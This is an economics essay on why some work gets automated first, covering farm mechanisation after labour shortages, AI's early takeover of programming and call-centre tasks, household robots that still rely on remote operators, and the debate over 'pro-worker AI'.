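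Around the time the suit began, the US agriculture secretary, Bob Bergland, took a position close to the farm workers' by opposing federal spending on research that would replace willing workers with machines. There is a good case for this, since taxpayers were helping to pay for a machine that harmed some of the poorest workers in the country. But a rule like Bergland's would have been hard to apply to the tomato harvester, because when Hanna and Lorenzen began, nobody could have known that the government would send most of the pickers home before the machine replaced them. Without Hanna and Lorenzen's work, tomato growers in 1965 might well have planted less, as lettuce growers did. Compensating displaced workers would have addressed the unfairness more directly, and Schmitz and Seckler recommended policies to share the gains and losses from new technology more evenly.

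### Other shortages

The Great Mississippi Flood of 1927 caused a similar labour shortage. Many Black farm labourers left the flooded counties and didn't return. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu found that landowners there later mechanised more than landowners in comparable counties. San notes that farmland values fell too, which suggests that these landowners would also have preferred to keep their workers.

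Outside agriculture, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries whose workforces aged faster installed more industrial robots. This is more relevant to modern industry than evidence from a flood or a harvest, but the cause is harder to establish because ageing happens slowly and countries differ in many other ways. The cause is clearer in Hanlon's study of British cotton during the American Civil War, but those mills were short of raw cotton, not workers.

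California's raisin growers are a counterexample, because they had a way to mechanize and most didn't use it. Picking grapes by hand and laying them on trays to dry takes about 19 hours of work per ton of raisins. In the 1960s researchers developed a way to dry the grapes on the vine, which takes about 3 hours per ton at harvest and another 1.3 later in the season, and roughly doubles the yield. But growers have to replant their vineyards and build new trellises, which costs nearly $14,000 an acre, and for decades they could still hire immigrant workers cheaply. Charlton and colleagues report that only about 9% of the state's raisin acreage used the method by 2017.

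Lettuce growers got automated thinners about fifty years after the braceros left. These machines use cameras to recognise the plants and a spray to kill the surplus ones. In one trial that Charlton and colleagues cite, they cut the labour for thinning an acre from 7.3 hours to 2, and the labour cost from about $113 to $43.

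## Software and call centres: tasks that AI took over early

Programmers and call centres now use large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text or computer code on request. Programming changed quickly and without a labour shortage, whereas lettuce growers waited about fifty years for an automated thinner after they lost their workers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI wrote a few per cent of new code at the start of 2025 and more than 80% of it by May 2026. Call-centre employment has also begun to fall. High wages might explain why AI took over programming tasks early, but they can't explain the change in call centres, where many workers earn very little.

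### How much programming AI does

The 80% figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September 2026 the share was over 90%, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, as cited in Ducellier (2026), *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*. Anthropic's engineers now mostly tell Claude what to build, then review the result.

It's harder to say how much more engineers get done. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In its filing, the company put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times. A jump that large in three months probably means lines of code have become a poor guide to useful work. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that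 AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks even this was somewhat high.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and few companies would pay for that.

AI has taken over less of research than of coding. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1% in February, and Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Anthropic had Claude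 rate a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, so Claude was judging itself. Outside evaluators will monitor such figures, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because its engineers built the tool and know it better than anyone. A test by Cognition, which sells the coding program Devin, gives less impressive results. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 experienced developers wrote tasks based on open-source projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading reflects whether they would accept the AI's code into their project, and code that fails an essential requirement gets zero. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

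Cognition finds that models are very good at following detailed instructions but struggle to infer what a user wants but hasn't said. For example, a model may fix a bug where the user pointed it out and leave the same bug in nearby code. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90% figure, since an engineer who directs and corrects the model can supply what it missed.

### Why programming came early

Programmers are expensive, so firms will pay a lot for a tool that saves an hour of their time. Many firms employ them, and an AI company can serve one more firm over the internet for little more than the cost of computing. Lawyers and managers are also expensive and widely employed, but programming is easier to automate than most other well-paid office work for two technical reasons.

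AI took over programming tasks early partly because programmers have put an enormous amount of code online for models to train on, often with discussion of what went wrong and how someone fixed it. A computer can also often check the answer, which developers use in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes the successful approaches more likely. If the score comes from running a test, it costs almost nothing, and the model can practise on a vast number of problems without anyone reading its answers.

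*Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Cognition took Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning for coding, and gave it more. The model's score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on an earlier version of FrontierCode and from 68.5% to 73.0% on another coding test.

Anthropic's experiments show how much a clear score helps. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, Anthropic set an AI safety research problem with a scoring rule that people had written. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible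 results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 per hour of agent work.

However, people had chosen the problem, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much weaker than people at deciding what is worth working on. There is no quick test of that skill, because a choice of research project may take years to prove right or wrong. Still, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged the results. Checkable tasks seem to be automated first, and it's much less clear how long the others will take.

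Tests also make mistakes less costly for the buyer. A company can run tests before it releases new code and catch many errors while they are still cheap to fix.

AI companies also had reason to begin with code because they employ many programmers themselves. A company that uses its own tool keeps all of the savings and has no selling costs, and its engineers notice quickly when the tool fails. Anthropic stands to gain more than payroll savings, because better coding models help it build the next model sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic doesn't manage it.

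### Call centres

Automated customer service is older than automated programming. When Acemoglu and Restrepo listed the main commercial uses of AI in 2019, they included customer support, translation and accounting, but not programming. Early customer service systems could handle simple requests. Language models can hold something closer to a conversation, and employment started to fall soon after they arrived.

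Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio, a workforce-data company, has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, and only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The fall began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

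The Philippines seems to contradict this. The country's contact-centre association reported that employment rose by 4% in 2025, from 1.62 million to 1.68 million, and it expects another 2.8% in 2026 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association's president said this growth counters the idea that AI displaces workers.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. The Philippine total includes back-office work such as accounting and human resources, and it runs only to the end of 2025. Companies may also be moving calls from rich countries to the Philippines, so the Philippine industry could grow while the world total shrinks. AI may encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when AI reduces language barriers. More than a dozen foreign outsourcing firms expanded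 in the Philippines within a year, according to Nearshore Americas.

The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that an industry can grow while AI displaces some of its workers, and that it might have grown faster without AI. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an over-optimistic target, which required growth of 9.6% a year when the industry had been growing by 3.7%.

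AI can also make agents faster without replacing them. Punongbayan cites research in which an AI assistant raised the number of customer problems that agents solved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains for the least experienced. If every call centre had such an assistant and the number of problems stayed the same, the industry would need 13% fewer agents. The actual fall is 5.3%, so either many firms don't use these tools fully or customers are asking for more help, but we can't determine which from the totals.

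In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

### Why low pay didn't protect call centres

Philippine contact centres took in $33.9 billion in 2025. That is about $20,000 per worker, or roughly $10 an hour for someone who works 2,000 hours a year, and it covers buildings, managers and profit as well as wages. Automating an hour of this work is therefore worth far less than automating an hour of programming. But low pay alone doesn't deter developers, because there are so many hours of this work that the market is very large, and the $33.9 billion is for just one country.

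Development was also cheap once the models existed. To automate phone support, a company can rent a language model that others built for many purposes, including code, whereas nobody could have adapted the tomato harvester to pick lettuce in this way. The company still has to connect the model to customer accounts and stop it from promising refunds the company doesn't offer, but that costs much less than starting from scratch.

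Offshoring had already prepared call-centre work for automation. To send calls abroad, a company has to separate them from the rest of the business, write scripts and record how long each call takes. Hiru News notes that repetitiveness makes this work both easy to offshore and suitable for automation. An outsourcing contract also sets a price for the work, which the company can compare directly with the price of a program.

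Prices for AI have been falling too. Customers' cost per task was 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to a company filing (Rijo 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Competitors push prices down further. Cognition's SWE-2 came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on the earlier FrontierCode test and cost 64% less. On the harder version, however, it scored only 23.9%, about half of Opus 5.5's score.

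The best argument that wages do determine the order of automation is that AI gets cheaper over time. Suppose AI can do both kinds of work, and replacing an hour of either costs $50 at first. AI is then worth using in place of a programmer who costs $60 an hour, but not a call-centre agent who costs $10. If each new model cuts the cost by 40%, the fourth brings it to about $6.50, and the agent's work becomes worth automating too. In practice, an hour of phone calls needs much less computing than an hour of difficult programming, so the delay between the two should be shorter than this example implies.

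Mistakes can matter more than the price of computing. Suppose an agent who costs $10 an hour solves six problems in that time, so each costs $1.67. A program that costs 20 cents per attempt appears to solve 60% of the problems, and agents handle the rest. The average cost falls to 87 cents, a saving of 80 cents per problem. Now suppose one in ten of the customers the program appears to have helped got a wrong answer, and the company loses $15 of business from each of them. That is 6% of all customers, for an average loss of 90 cents per problem. The loss exceeds the saving, so the company would have done better to leave all the problems to its agents.

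A failed test shows a software company that its code is wrong, but a call centre may not find out that it gave a wrong answer, because the customer may not come back. Call centres do have some checks, such as whether the customer rings again about the same problem. These are slower and less reliable than a software test, which may be one reason AI hasn't taken over more of the calls.

Large operators nevertheless expect to save money. TP, one of the biggest, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme of AI and other cost cuts, and the head of TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Executives have reason to sound optimistic, but if the 50% figure is right, Acemoglu and Restrepo's term "so-so" no longer fits automated customer service well.

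### Could wages have predicted the order?

The table sets out the causes for both trades. The first four are mainly economic and the last two are technical.

| Cause | Software | Call centres |
|---|---|---|
| High pay | Yes | No |
| Large market | Yes | Yes |
| Low cost of serving another user | Yes | Yes |
| AI developers use it themselves | Heavily | For their own support desks |
| Plenty of text to learn from | Yes, much of it public | Yes, but mostly in company records |
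| Automatic checks | Often | Partly |

A model that ranked tasks by hourly pay to predict which ones AI would take over first would have put programming, surgery and company management near the top and call centre work near the bottom. It would have been right about programming but wrong about most of the other tasks. It would also have been wrong in 2019, when companies were already using AI for customer support but hardly at all for programming.

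Ranking tasks by total pay (hourly rate times hours worked) works better because it moves call centres up the list. But it also moves up cleaning, nursing and cooking, which involve physical work that language models can't do.

A purely technical ranking has the opposite problem. Checkability and training text can be used to predict which tasks AI is likely to do well, but not which of those tasks a company will spend billions on. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, helped by rules that make it easy to tell who has won, but this had little effect on the labour market because hardly anyone pays for chess.

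Technical progress seems to explain the timing, since programmers had been expensive for decades and AI took over most of Anthropic's coding only when the models became good enough. Pay and market size help to explain why companies put so much effort into code, out of all the tasks language models could do. These cases support induced innovation less strongly than the bracero evidence does, because no outside event suddenly made programmers or call-centre agents scarcer. The theory would predict the early decline of call centres in rich countries, but offshoring would produce the same pattern.

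### What workers want and what start-ups build

The person who pays for automation is often not the person who does the task. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers were positive about automating 46% of the tasks. The researchers then matched the tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. In 41% of the matches, the start-up was working on a task that workers had little wish to automate.

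Start-ups that ignored workers' wishes would probably have produced an even larger mismatch, since workers were unenthusiastic about more than half of the tasks. The study counts companies rather than the money they spend, and it predates the models that now write most of Anthropic's code. Workers' answers may have changed since they started using those models.

Anthropic (2026) found that 35% of a sample of conversations on Claude.ai concerned tasks from computing and mathematical occupations, more than for any other kind of work. Coding probably makes up a larger share of all Claude use, because programmers have been moving from the website to tools that connect to Claude directly. The sample covers only people who chose to use Claude, so it suggests that many programmers took up AI willingly, but it can't show what other workers want.

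Call-centre agents usually have less say, because their employer or its client decides which calls reach them. One outsourcing worker, Ponce, told reporters that when the AI assistant solves a client's problem, it leaves the human agents "with no tasks to work on".

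## Household robots: why chores remain largely manual

In 2024 the fantasy writer Joanna Maciejewska wrote online that she wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes so she could do art and writing, not the other way round. Many people agreed, because companies were already selling AI that wrote and drew. Her wish is still mostly unmet. In October 2026 the roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot can reliably handle the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket to ironing. Yet a humanoid robot had just run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a competition in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record.

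Floor cleaning is the main exception. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes household robots, mostly vacuum cleaners and mops, as the most widely produced and sold robots in the world. Floor cleaning tolerates mistakes, since a small robot that bumps into a chair can turn round and carry on.

### Robots on sale and in trials

1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000. Customers can also rent one for $499 a month with a six-month minimum, according to Merritt (2026), who lists unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among its simple tasks. It runs for four hours on a charge. It can't cook or work outdoors, and its body mustn't get wet, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. On its page *NEO*, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy", such as getting the door, and says an employee can supervise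 the robot remotely at a scheduled time for harder chores, such as laundry. In October 2026 the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported that NEO was on sale but that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, rents out cleaning by the hour instead. Since July 2026 it has charged selected households $30 an hour, usually for two robots. A person operates each robot from a central location and decides when to let it work on its own. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that people still operated the robots this way in December, when the company was also serving Los Angeles. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), Tau's chief executive said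 that vacuuming works "pretty well already" and that wiping a counter is "pretty doable". Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, said in the same report that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job.

Other companies are at a similar stage. In May a start-up called Gatsby sent a robot to clean a San Francisco flat for about three hours. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* says that the robot worked alone in the flat, but this doesn't rule out a remote operator. According to New Atlas, Isaac 0, a stationary robot from Weave Robotics, folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes, and a remote operator sometimes helps with tricky garments.

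In Wuhan, a humanoid robot called SeeLight S1 heated and served breakfast in under eight minutes, but in a model flat. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported on 7 June that the first 100 had entered household testing. A day later, *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026) described the same free trial as planned for the third quarter.

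Where a remote operator does the steering, a machine hasn't really taken over the task. A person still does it, from another building.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

A factory can arrange for parts to arrive in the same position every time, while a family leaves clothes, toys and furniture in new places every day. Fabric is especially difficult for robots to handle. Fung points out that when a robot lifts one corner of a T-shirt, the rest of the shirt changes shape, and a sleeve may be inside out or trapped under a towel. The robot has to notice when something has gone wrong and adjust.

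Robots also have far less training data than language models do, because people don't normally record the joint movements and finger pressures involved in folding shirts. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection, pools more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. But skills don't transfer neatly between types, because a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to make a reach that a fixed arm makes easily. Some knowledge does carry over, according to Robohub, such as where a shirt's shoulders are likely to be.

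Remote operators help with this problem because each session can show the robot how a person would do the job. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Tau first trains its robots to imitate people. So these companies may be willing to lose money on early customers to collect training data. In return, the customer gives up some privacy. Hertog and Hollis (2022), in *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?*, note that even a cleaning robot's data could reveal a household's size and routines.

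A household robot's mistakes can be dangerous as well as annoying. A robot strong enough to carry a full laundry basket could hurt a child if the robot fell. The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with a 60-kilogram humanoid for a year. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) reports that it broke crockery and that no insurer would cover it. 1X has tried to reduce the risk by giving its NEO robot a soft body and hands that sense touch and control their force. But Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

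Tau requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, and its robots don't touch medication, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Requiring an adult at home is sensible, but it takes away part of what the customer is paying for, because someone who has to stay in the flat can read or write while the robots vacuum but can't go out to work.

### What an hour of robot housework costs

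NEO's price allows a rough comparison with hiring a cleaner. Suppose that the robot lasts five years, costs $1,000 a year in repairs and electricity, and saves its owners seven hours of work a week. The cost is then

($20,000 + 5 × $1,000) ÷ (5 × 52 × 7 hours) ≈ $13.74 for each hour saved

Everything here except the price is a guess, and the guesses matter a lot. The rental row below leaves out electricity and assumes that 1X pays for repairs.

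| | 3 hours saved a week | 7 hours saved a week | 14 hours saved a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, lasts five years | $32 | $14 | $7 |
| Bought, lasts three years | $49 | $21 | $11 |
| Rented at $499 a month | $38 | $16 | $8 |

Working-age adults in rich countries do an estimated three to four hours of unpaid domestic work a day, so seven hours a week would be a quarter to a third of one adult's share. Any time the owners spend tidying up before the robot starts or redoing its work must also be subtracted from the hours saved. If that takes two hours a week, the cost in the first row rises from $14 to $19.

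Fortune (2025) puts the price of a human housekeeper at $170 to $220 a visit. If a visit lasts four hours, that is $43 to $55 an hour, so a robot at $14 an hour would be a bargain for a family that already pays for cleaning. A family that does its own chores may be willing to pay much less than $14 for a free hour. The robot also costs about as much in countries where a cleaner charges $5 an hour. For well-off American households, the price of the hardware therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than the lack of proof that a robot can save them seven hours a week without help.

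Remote help would add considerably to the cost. If a robot works at half a person's speed and needs an operator half of the time, each hour it saves takes an hour of the operator's work. With operators paid $15 an hour, the total cost is about $29 per hour saved. 1X may cover this at first, but it couldn't do so indefinitely. A company could reduce the cost by hiring operators in poorer countries, much as companies moved call centers abroad.

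A cleaning service can keep its robots busy, as a commercial laundry did with its machines. Tau's robots cost $50,000 each to make. Over five years, a robot that works 30 hours a week costs $6.41 an hour, while one that works seven hours a week in a single home costs $27.47. But even at 30 hours a week, two robots cost nearly $13 an hour, which leaves about $17 of Tau's $30 for the operators, the van and the travel time. Tau is probably losing money on these visits, so its price isn't good evidence of how cheap robot cleaning has become.

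Tau's chief executive says many early customers had no cleaner before, or rarely used one. That suggests some demand from people who do their own housework, though people who apply to a robot trial are probably keener than most.

### Which chores people want to hand over

People dislike some chores much more than others, a difference the cost example leaves out. In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Pang and colleagues used a survey in which 1,949 people each rated 50 activities by how much they wanted a robot to do them. The researchers grouped the activities into the categories of the American Time Use Survey and compared the resulting ranking with how long Americans spend on each category and how they say they feel while doing it.

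The time people spent on an activity had almost no relationship to how much they wanted a robot to do it (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). People were keener to automate activities that made them less happy (a correlation of −0.36 with happiness) and those that caused more pain (0.30). Cooking takes more time than any other household activity but ranked last of 20 in desire for a robot. Cleaning up the kitchen ranked second and laundry seventh, so Maciejewska's choice of dishes and laundry was fairly typical.

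These are moderate correlations from an exploratory study. The researchers tested time and six feelings across six groups of people, and six of the 42 correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, when chance would produce about two. Different people rated the robots and kept the time diaries. Nobody had to name a price, so a developer can't learn from the study whether people would pay $3 or $30 an hour to avoid washing dishes. Still, it suggests that a developer who considers only how much time chores take may build a cooking robot that few households want.

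### The ten-year forecast

Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts, 29 in Britain and 36 in Japan, how much of the time people spend on 17 domestic tasks could be automated within ten years. Following the Delphi method, the experts answered separately, then saw the group's results and could revise their estimates. The average estimate was 39%, with 44% for housework and 28% for care. Grocery shopping was highest at nearly 60% and physical childcare lowest at 21% (University of Oxford, *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*, 2023).

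The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so more than half of the ten years has passed. Progress on physical chores looks slow, since companies still use remote operators for vacuuming. The experts' ranking of the tasks seems more plausible, because a program can order groceries without hands, although someone still has to pack and deliver them. None of the robots described above looks after children.

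But the experts were estimating what would become technically possible, so low sales don't prove them wrong. They also didn't predict steady progress. AI took over most of Anthropic's coding in little more than a year, and a similar jump in robotics before 2031 would make their 39% estimate look reasonable. Remote operators are now collecting the kind of data that might produce such a jump.

The answers also varied by country and gender. British experts expected 42% on average and Japanese experts 36%. Men were more optimistic than women in Britain, but less optimistic in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues connect the gender difference to the division of housework, since working-age men in Japan spend 18% as much time on domestic work as women do, compared with 56% in Britain. The sample was small and not representative, so this is only suggestive.

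### Care robots in Japan

A household market for robots has yet to develop, but Japan's government subsidises nursing homes that buy them, for example to lift residents or monitor them in bed. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used differences in subsidies between prefectures to estimate how the robots affected staffing. Homes that adopted robots because of the subsidies employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which the economists think reflects a lighter workload.

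In a later paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), the same economists found that homes with robots restrained residents less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. This evidence is weaker because well-run homes may be both quicker to buy robots and better at caring for people.

Hertog and Hollis cite a more critical study of Japanese care homes, in which robots added to caregivers' tasks, made parts of the work less skilled and raised costs. Both accounts could be true, since a home might employ more people either because robots made the job easier to fill or because someone had to fetch, attach and clean them. Better staff retention favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

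Neither account shows robots replacing many carers, even with public money and favourable conditions. A nursing home can share a lifting machine among dozens of residents and has trained staff on hand when it goes wrong, while a family caring for one grandparent has neither advantage.

### Inventors and the people they invent for

Some people blame the neglect of chores on most inventors being men, who do less housework. Women made up only about 13% of the inventors on US patents in 2019, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office. There is good evidence that inventors' sex affects what they invent. *Who do we invent for?* (2021), by Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson, found that among US biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010, all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health.

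An effect of that size wouldn't be enough to explain the shortage of laundry robots. If women were also 35% more likely than men to work on inventions for household chores, raising their share of inventors from 13% to 50% would increase the number of such inventions by about 12%. That increase would be useful, but robots would still have difficulty handling shirts. The true figure for chores could be higher or lower, since medical research is a very different field.

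Men have also put a lot of effort into automating housework. Both designers who added motors to washing machines in 1907 were men. In the survey that Ray and colleagues used, which asked what chores people wanted a robot to do, men ranked laundry much higher than women did, while women gave more priority to repairs and lawn care. Both sexes seem keener to automate the work they do less of. A male engineer may therefore be happy to build a laundry robot, though he may know less about what it has to do.

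Inequality between men and women could matter more by lowering the price of women's labour. In 2014 only 25% of Japanese households owned a dishwasher, compared with 41% of British households in 2011. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest small homes and the low cost of women's labour as possible reasons. If a wife can earn little outside the home, or her husband controls the money and doesn't wash up, the household will pay little to save an hour of her time, and inventors of either sex will see a small market.

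## The proposal for pro-worker AI and its critics

Household robots may be one useful technology that inventors are neglecting. Some economists think the problem is wider, and that AI companies put too much effort into replacing people and too little into tools that would make people's work more valuable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call such tools "pro-worker AI" in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) and want governments to encourage them. Critics doubt that anyone can identify these tools in advance, or that markets neglect them.

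### Five kinds of technology

Air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, although both direct traffic. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, while a controller needs years of training. Expertise is well paid only if someone needs it and few people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds:

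| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting (speeds up workers at their current tasks) | Electric cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting (improves a machine already in use) | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Automation | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling (lets less expert workers do experts' tasks) | Blood-oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
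| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Rises |

A faster tool doesn't count as clearly good for workers because the price of their work can fall. Suppose an electrician who wired one office a day for $400 can now wire two. If competition cuts the price to $180 an office, the electrician takes in only $360 a day. But a new task, such as installing fibre-optic cable, creates demand for knowledge that hardly anyone had before, so nobody's existing skill loses value.

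To show how important new tasks have been, Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But new work isn't always well paid, as Amazon's warehouse jobs show. It can also be good for workers in general without helping the people whom machines displaced. Since 1980 much of it has been in professional and managerial jobs, which the factory and office workers who lost out to automation often weren't qualified for.

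The paper's main example is aircraft maintenance, which employed 161,000 mechanics and technicians in the United States in 2024, at a median wage of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for this work. The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair. Airlines would still need someone to do the physical work, but they would have no reason to pay for expertise. The Assistant suggests tests and completes paperwork for a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder problems. It would also let novices compete with experienced mechanics, so its effect on pay is mixed.

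Only the last tool, Liftoff, passes the test completely. It trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job that almost nobody does yet, so it creates no competition for anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this makes it unusual.

Their real examples are less clear-cut. A tool at the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time engineers need to write maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. A Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converts between speech and text. These couriers had been getting worse reviews than their colleagues, and afterwards they got better ones than their colleagues. This is a real benefit, but it comes from letting more people do an existing job, which looks more like levelling than creating a new task.

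Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies: shaping AI in health care and education, building AI expertise in government, directing research grants, holding prize-style competitions, taxing labour and equipment more equally, enforcing antitrust law, giving workers a voice, protecting their expertise from uncompensated use in AI training, and loosening occupational licensing.

### Why firms might automate too much

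Acemoglu and colleagues think firms mostly don't want to buy pro-worker tools, even if the tools make workers more productive, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal. One of their explanations is that automation can move money from workers to shareholders. Some workers earn more than they could in their next-best job, and economists call the difference a rent. Suppose a mechanic costs an airline $40 an hour but could earn $30 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $35. Buying the machine saves the airline $5 an hour, but the economy loses $5 because it has spent $35 to free an hour of work worth $30.

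Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that this kind of waste offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They also attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of workers to automation, and about a fifth of that share to lost rents.

This is the best-supported of the alleged market failures. It can also apply to low-paid work, since a call-centre agent on $10 an hour earns a rent if the next-best job pays $8. But the size of the waste depends on how much of a high wage is a rent. If part of the wage compensates people for night shifts or dangerous conditions, society also gains when a machine spares them that work. The estimate also predates today's language models, and it is evidence of too much automation rather than of too few new tasks.

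Another explanation is that developers build what their customers want. If customers prefer automation because it lets them capture rents, developers will supply it, but this only passes on the customers' distortion. Path dependence could add a separate distortion, because the leading AI companies have built their products and sales teams around automation, and start-ups tend to make things that those companies will buy.

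This argument is weaker for AI than for energy, where knowing how to build a better petrol engine may not help much in building a better battery. Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using the same technology. The language model that replaces a call-centre agent can also advise a mechanic, so past spending on the model makes both uses cheaper. Only the software around the model and the relationships with customers are specific to automation. The paper also concedes that the market might correct itself in the longer run.

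Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues blame the field's devotion to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers who see AGI as the highest goal will spend less time on tools for electricians. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. An executive who expects AGI within a few years would also see little point in a tool that helps people do work AGI will soon take over. Passing over such tools is a sensible business decision if the forecast is right, but a mistake otherwise.

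### Estimating the distortion

Acemoglu tried to measure such distortions in the April 2023 draft of *Distorted Innovation*. In his model, scientists do too much research on one of two competing technologies, such as petrol and electric cars, if that technology causes harm that nobody pays for, or if its sellers can charge a larger markup over cost. Path dependence makes the error worse.

For unpaid harm, his results closely follow this formula:

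best ratio ÷ actual ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ))

The ratio compares the harmful technology with its alternative. τ is the harm as a fraction of the value produced, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and δ is the strength of path dependence, which ranges from 0 to just under 1.

For automation, Acemoglu estimated that σ is 1.69 and δ is 0.23, using patents from 66 countries whose workforces were ageing at different rates. He put the harm at 0.07, based on how many jobs robots eliminate and the roughly 15% of pay that people typically lose after losing a job. The exponent is then about 2.8, and 0.93 to the power of 2.8 is 0.82. With a harm of 7%, the ratio of automation to other technology should therefore be 18% lower.

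| | Automation | Health care | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology the market favours | Automation | Cures over prevention | Fossil fuels |
| Source of the distortion | Lost wages | Higher markups on cures | Carbon damage within the US |
| Best ratio ÷ actual ratio | 0.79–0.82 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.44–0.57 |
| Loss of welfare | About 1% | 5–6% of health consumption | 2–3% |

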